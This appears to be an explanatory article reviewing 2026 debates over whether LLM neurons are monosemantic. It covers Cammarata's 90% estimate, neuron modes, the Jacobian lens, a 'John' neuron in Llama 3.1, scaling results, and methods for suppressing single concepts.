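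The chain describes what activates the neuron, but its effect on the output is simpler. If the activation has the same sign each time, the neuron adds a multiple of the same output vector after "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself", and ablating it removes that contribution in all three contexts. Whether the predictions then change depends on how later layers use the vector in each context.

A chain of loose associations can link almost any two words, so the hypothesis needs evidence about the order in which a neuron's responses appear. A neuron that responded to "do it yourself" before it responded to "diy" would count against this chain. Cammarata reports that researchers can now watch neurons grow during training, and that the pattern has held everywhere he has looked. A useful control would be to ask judges to connect responses from two different neurons. If they found equally convincing chains,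 a plausible chain would be poor evidence of recursive generalization.

Another of his examples complicates using translations as a test. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviewed the essay, quotes a passage about a neuron that was mostly active on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses containing Base64, a code that represents data as letters and digits. The Base64 turned out to encode words with "pr", and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr". The neuron's inputs were in different scripts, but spelling seems to have been what they shared. A response in a second script is therefore good evidence of a concept only if the researcher has ruled out a spelling connection.

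### What "one main job" means

From preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the other 2 to 4%. He warns against putting much weight on the exact numbers, because they depend on what a researcher counts as one job, such as whether similar idioms in two languages are one job or two, and on how weak an activation can be before the researcher ignores it.

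A neuron that seems to stand for one thing can be closer to a topic neuron when its weak activations are included. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump that also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds most strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The Titanic neuron would seem to represent a single ship if a researcher looked only at its strong activations.

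The Titanic neuron also seemed to have unrelated functions, but in many of these cases it was detecting that "boat" would come next. The analysis tool used only the preceding text, so it did not show the connection. This is a reason to check the text that follows a neuron's activations before concluding that the neuron represents unrelated concepts.

Cammarata's estimate is for individual poles, but zero ablation removes both poles of a neuron. If the two poles were independent, only about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs could still differ. Experiments on more neurons are also more likely to include poles whose function is unknown. If 3% of poles do something nobody understands, a random set of ten poles has a 26% chance of including at least one, and a set of 3,000 would include about 90. So even if Cammarata's estimate is right, a large ablation could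 easily affect unrelated words.

### Modes and descriptions

Tigges and colleagues provide more systematic evidence in a companion paper to the essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The ablation described earlier removed the weakest 92.2% of activations among the neurons in these experts, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

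To find out what a neuron does when it matters, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output. They grouped these connections into "modes", each with its own role in the computation. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. The others had a few, and some were polysemantic, with modes for unrelated concepts. One neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare mode for tornadoes.

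Modes are more useful for counting a neuron's functions than the topics of the texts that activate it. Two texts that look unrelated to a person may belong to the same mode if the same earlier neurons drive the activation and it affects the same later neurons. Tigges and colleagues note that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what someone regards as a single concept, so they treat similarity of meaning as a secondary question. A neuron with one mode need not represent one concept in the ordinary sense. For example, a neuron that always promotes words beginning with a vowel could have a single mode.

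AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and a judge model used these descriptions to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random passages with 95% accuracy. That's impressive, but the test may not distinguish between related concepts. Random passages seldom mention dogs, so "the word dog", "pets" and "going for walks" might all do well as descriptions of a dog neuron. To find out which description was right, the judge would have to be tested on passages about hounds, cats and walks without a dog.

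In a harder test, simulation, the judge model used only the description to estimate how active a neuron would be on each token, in the range where the neuron is strongly active. These estimates reversed 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron that could be reversed. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that could be reversed, the simulated activations would lower the loss by about 0.006. To score well, a description therefore has to be right about activations that affect the model's predictions. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL neurons rarely had the causal role that GPT-4's labels implied, so this looks like progress, though both the models and the tests were different.

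The agents were also able to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. Researchers could adapt this method to test whether a neuron responds to a word or a concept by asking for text that avoids the obvious words. If "the animal on the lead barked at the postman" activated a neuron almost as strongly as a sentence containing "dog", the neuron would be responding to more than that word.

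### Reading a neuron's output with the J-lens

To predict a family effect, a researcher needs to know both what activates a neuron and what the neuron contributes to the output. Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, studied these contributions by reading each neuron's output vector with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic had introduced earlier in 2026.

The logit lens shows only a neuron's direct effect on each token. The J-lens also covers effects that pass through later layers. As Mowshowitz explains in *No Space Like J-Space*, it computes the average causal effect of changes in the residual stream on the model's eventual outputs, across a wide variety of contexts. If $r^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, the idea is roughly

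$$j_t^{(\ell)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial r^{(\ell)}}\right], \qquad \text{score}_{i,t} = w_{\text{out},i}\cdot j_t^{(\ell)},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over contexts. The score estimates how much the logit of token $t$ rises, on average, for each unit of neuron $i$'s activation.

If a neuron's output vector is perpendicular to the unembedding vector of "leash", the logit lens gives the neuron a score of zero for that word. But the neuron could still affect the word through later neurons. If each unit of its activation makes a later neuron raise the logit of "leash" by 0.6 in half of all contexts and has no effect in the rest, the J-lens score is the average, 0.3. This describes the neuron better than zero does, but the effect in any one context is either 0.6 or zero, so finding the effect in the sentences under study still requires an intervention in those sentences.

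Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure describes single contributions, so it doesn't rule out neurons that add the same vector in many unrelated contexts, or neurons whose positive pole promotes one concept and whose negative pole promotes another.

This result seems to conflict with Avrahamy and colleagues' finding that many output vectors mix several groups of words, but differences in method could explain the conflict. Avrahamy and colleagues projected the vectors directly onto the vocabulary, and several groups of words in one vector may still be related. If "leash", "kennel" and "puppy" formed separate groups, a dog neuron could contain all three without combining unrelated concepts.

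Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. That makes a word list for a neuron in a middle layer more believable. Oh and colleagues had found that only a fifth of a neuron's predicted effect on the logits remained after twelve layers, but they studied much smaller models with ungated neurons. Both results could hold in the same model, because a vector can keep pointing towards the same words while its effect on them weakens.

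### The neuron for "John"

Shone and Dunlap use a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as an illustration. It adds "John" both when the answer is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The word "John" doesn't appear in an automated description of what activates the neuron.

This neuron would look polysemantic if we judged it by the texts that activate it, since password-cracking software has little to do with the New Testament, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases. It is less clear whether this effect concerns a concept or a token. The only obvious concept that covers both cases is "things called John", which nearly describes the word form itself. The neuron is also near the end of the model's 32 layers, where many neurons affect particular tokens directly. The most natural reading is that it promotes the token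 "John", or the name in its various spellings, wherever earlier layers have determined that the name comes next.

Spanish would be a good test, because the evangelist is "Juan" in Spanish but the program keeps its English name. A neuron for the token "John" should help the model name the program in Spanish but not the evangelist. A neuron for the evangelist should do the opposite, and perhaps also promote "apostle". If the neuron helped with both "John" and "Juan", it would represent something more abstract than a token, though this could be a name rather than a person.

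By contrast, Mowshowitz describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers used J-lens directions to replace France with China inside a model. The model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency all changed to match. Those answers share no spelling, and each question got a different one. We should expect this pattern from a concept, whereas the "John" neuron, as far as its two examples show, contributes the same word to different questions. However, the researchers changed directions in the residual stream rather than single neurons.

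The neuron promotes "John" only when its activation is negative, which happens in these cases because its gate is open and its input is negative. The negative activation subtracts the neuron's output vector, which makes "John" more likely. A researcher who tried to boost the neuron by setting its activation to a high positive value would probably make "John" less likely, and might then conclude that the neuron suppresses the name.

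Ablating this neuron could affect how the model answers questions about both software and the Bible. Neither answer would necessarily change, though, since Shone and Dunlap found that a fact usually depends on many neurons for related concepts. For the Gospel question, some of these neurons might promote "John" and others the Bible or the apostles. Ablating all of them would probably affect a wider family of religious words, but no single neuron would cause that effect alone. A group of neurons that each promote a single thing can therefore look like a group of concept neurons.

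### How strong is the evidence?

Mowshowitz calls Cammarata's essay a solid and meaningful contribution that is overstated in some ways. In 2023, researchers on a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI judged about 1.7% of neurons to be interpretable, and many readers compared that with the new figure of 90%. Mowshowitz points out that the two figures are not directly comparable. The 2023 researchers studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model, using weaker tools and a different standard.

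It is fairer to compare results from the same model. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now thinks about 70% of neurons in a random sample of 500 from GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. The margin of error is about plus or minus 4 percentage points. Better tools therefore seem to explain much of the increase, unless the standard for counting a neuron as interpretable has become much looser.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he said several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. This seems to me the most serious objection, because people are good at finding a pattern in any set of examples. Annotators in a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues found one in 82% of random directions, slightly more than for real neurons. A figure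 of 90% would be much more convincing if the same judges, using the same tools, had found one main job in far fewer random directions.

Nanda also worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does but be unable to guarantee that they have found everything, Hindustan Times reports. A short search could miss the tornado mode of the Colorado neuron, for example. An ablation experiment would not reveal it unless the test sentences mentioned tornadoes.

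A separate dispute concerns how many neurons a model needs. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test by Tigges and colleagues on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each one, this group of researchers measured how many neurons the model had to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. They tested four families of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token:

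| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed for each prediction fell as model size increased in every model family. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

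These results don't measure what the neurons mean, so they don't refute the claim that most neurons have one main job. The account also includes a plan for a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure. Cammarata would probably expect the number of neurons needed to rise with model size. He trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. If language models behave similarly, a large model would need more neurons to cover the same concepts because each neuron covers less. A neuron that affects "dog", "terrier" and "poodle" together in a small model might have several narrower counterparts in a large one, so a family effect found in GPT-2 might not appear in a current model.

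Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, offer some support for this. They studied language models with up to 30 billion parameters, focusing on "Rosetta neurons", which have similar activation patterns in independently trained models. These neurons became more selective and specialised in larger models. Their number also grew more slowly than the models did. So the neurons that different models have in common do seem to get narrower, but they are a minority and make up a smaller proportion of larger models.

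In the reply, inneratom-ai also questions how far results from a mixture-of-experts model apply elsewhere. Expert neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sends to them. In two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method, rather than the router, sorted the tokens. A neuron that receives only tokens from recipes may look like a clean "ingredient" neuron because the router has removed everything else. The researchers hadn't yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the router depends much less on which token it receives. They found that this model needs 12% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%, when they included the expert that processes every token and ranked all the neurons together.

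### Sparing unrelated words

If a neuron responds to several concepts, researchers can try to interfere with only one of them. Haider and colleagues (2025) proposed a method for this, NeuronLens, in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. They found that even neurons that ranked highly for one concept usually responded to others, but the activations for different concepts tended to fall in different ranges. NeuronLens estimates the range for the target concept and changes the neuron only when its activation is in that range.

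Suppose a neuron's activations average 6 on text about dogs and 2 on text about HTTP requests, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. An intervention limited to activations between 4 and 8 would cover 95% of the dog cases and about 2% of the HTTP cases. If the HTTP average were 4, the same range would cover half of the HTTP cases.

Haider and colleagues report that their method suppressed the target concept and damaged other concepts less than ablating whole neurons did. Their concepts were categories of text, such as news topics and emotions, so the result doesn't show whether activation ranges can separate individual words.

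A sharp boundary treats an activation of 3.9 very differently from one of 4.1. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025) proposed a gradual alternative called Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities, or APP. The more likely an activation is to come from the target concept, the more APP weakens it. In the simplest version, a researcher multiplies the activation by the probability that it comes from something else. The table shows what would happen to the invented neuron if dogs and HTTP requests were equally common and their average activations were 6 and 4.

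| Original activation | Probability that the text is about dogs | After full ablation | After ablating the range 4 to 8 | After gradual suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 0 | 3 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 88% | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 98% | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Fereidouni and colleagues fully and partially suppressed both the models' own units and sparse autoencoder features. The features separated concepts better, and partially suppressing them controlled concepts more precisely than partially suppressing the original units. APP raised perplexity less than the other methods they compared and was still highly effective at removing the target concept.

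However, perplexity is a weak check on whether an intervention spares unrelated words. If "carburettor" makes up one in 100,000 tokens and an intervention raises the loss on that word by 5, making it about 150 times less likely, the average loss rises by only 0.00005. To find such side effects, researchers have to test the neuron's other modes directly, such as words for tornadoes for the Colorado neuron.

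Neither method can separate concepts that activate a neuron equally. If the "John" neuron is equally active for the program and the evangelist, an intervention would have to use context to distinguish them. The range of activations targeted can also determine how large a family appears to be. Suppressing only the Titanic neuron's strongest activations might affect little besides the ship, while a wider range would also include other voyages and steam engines.
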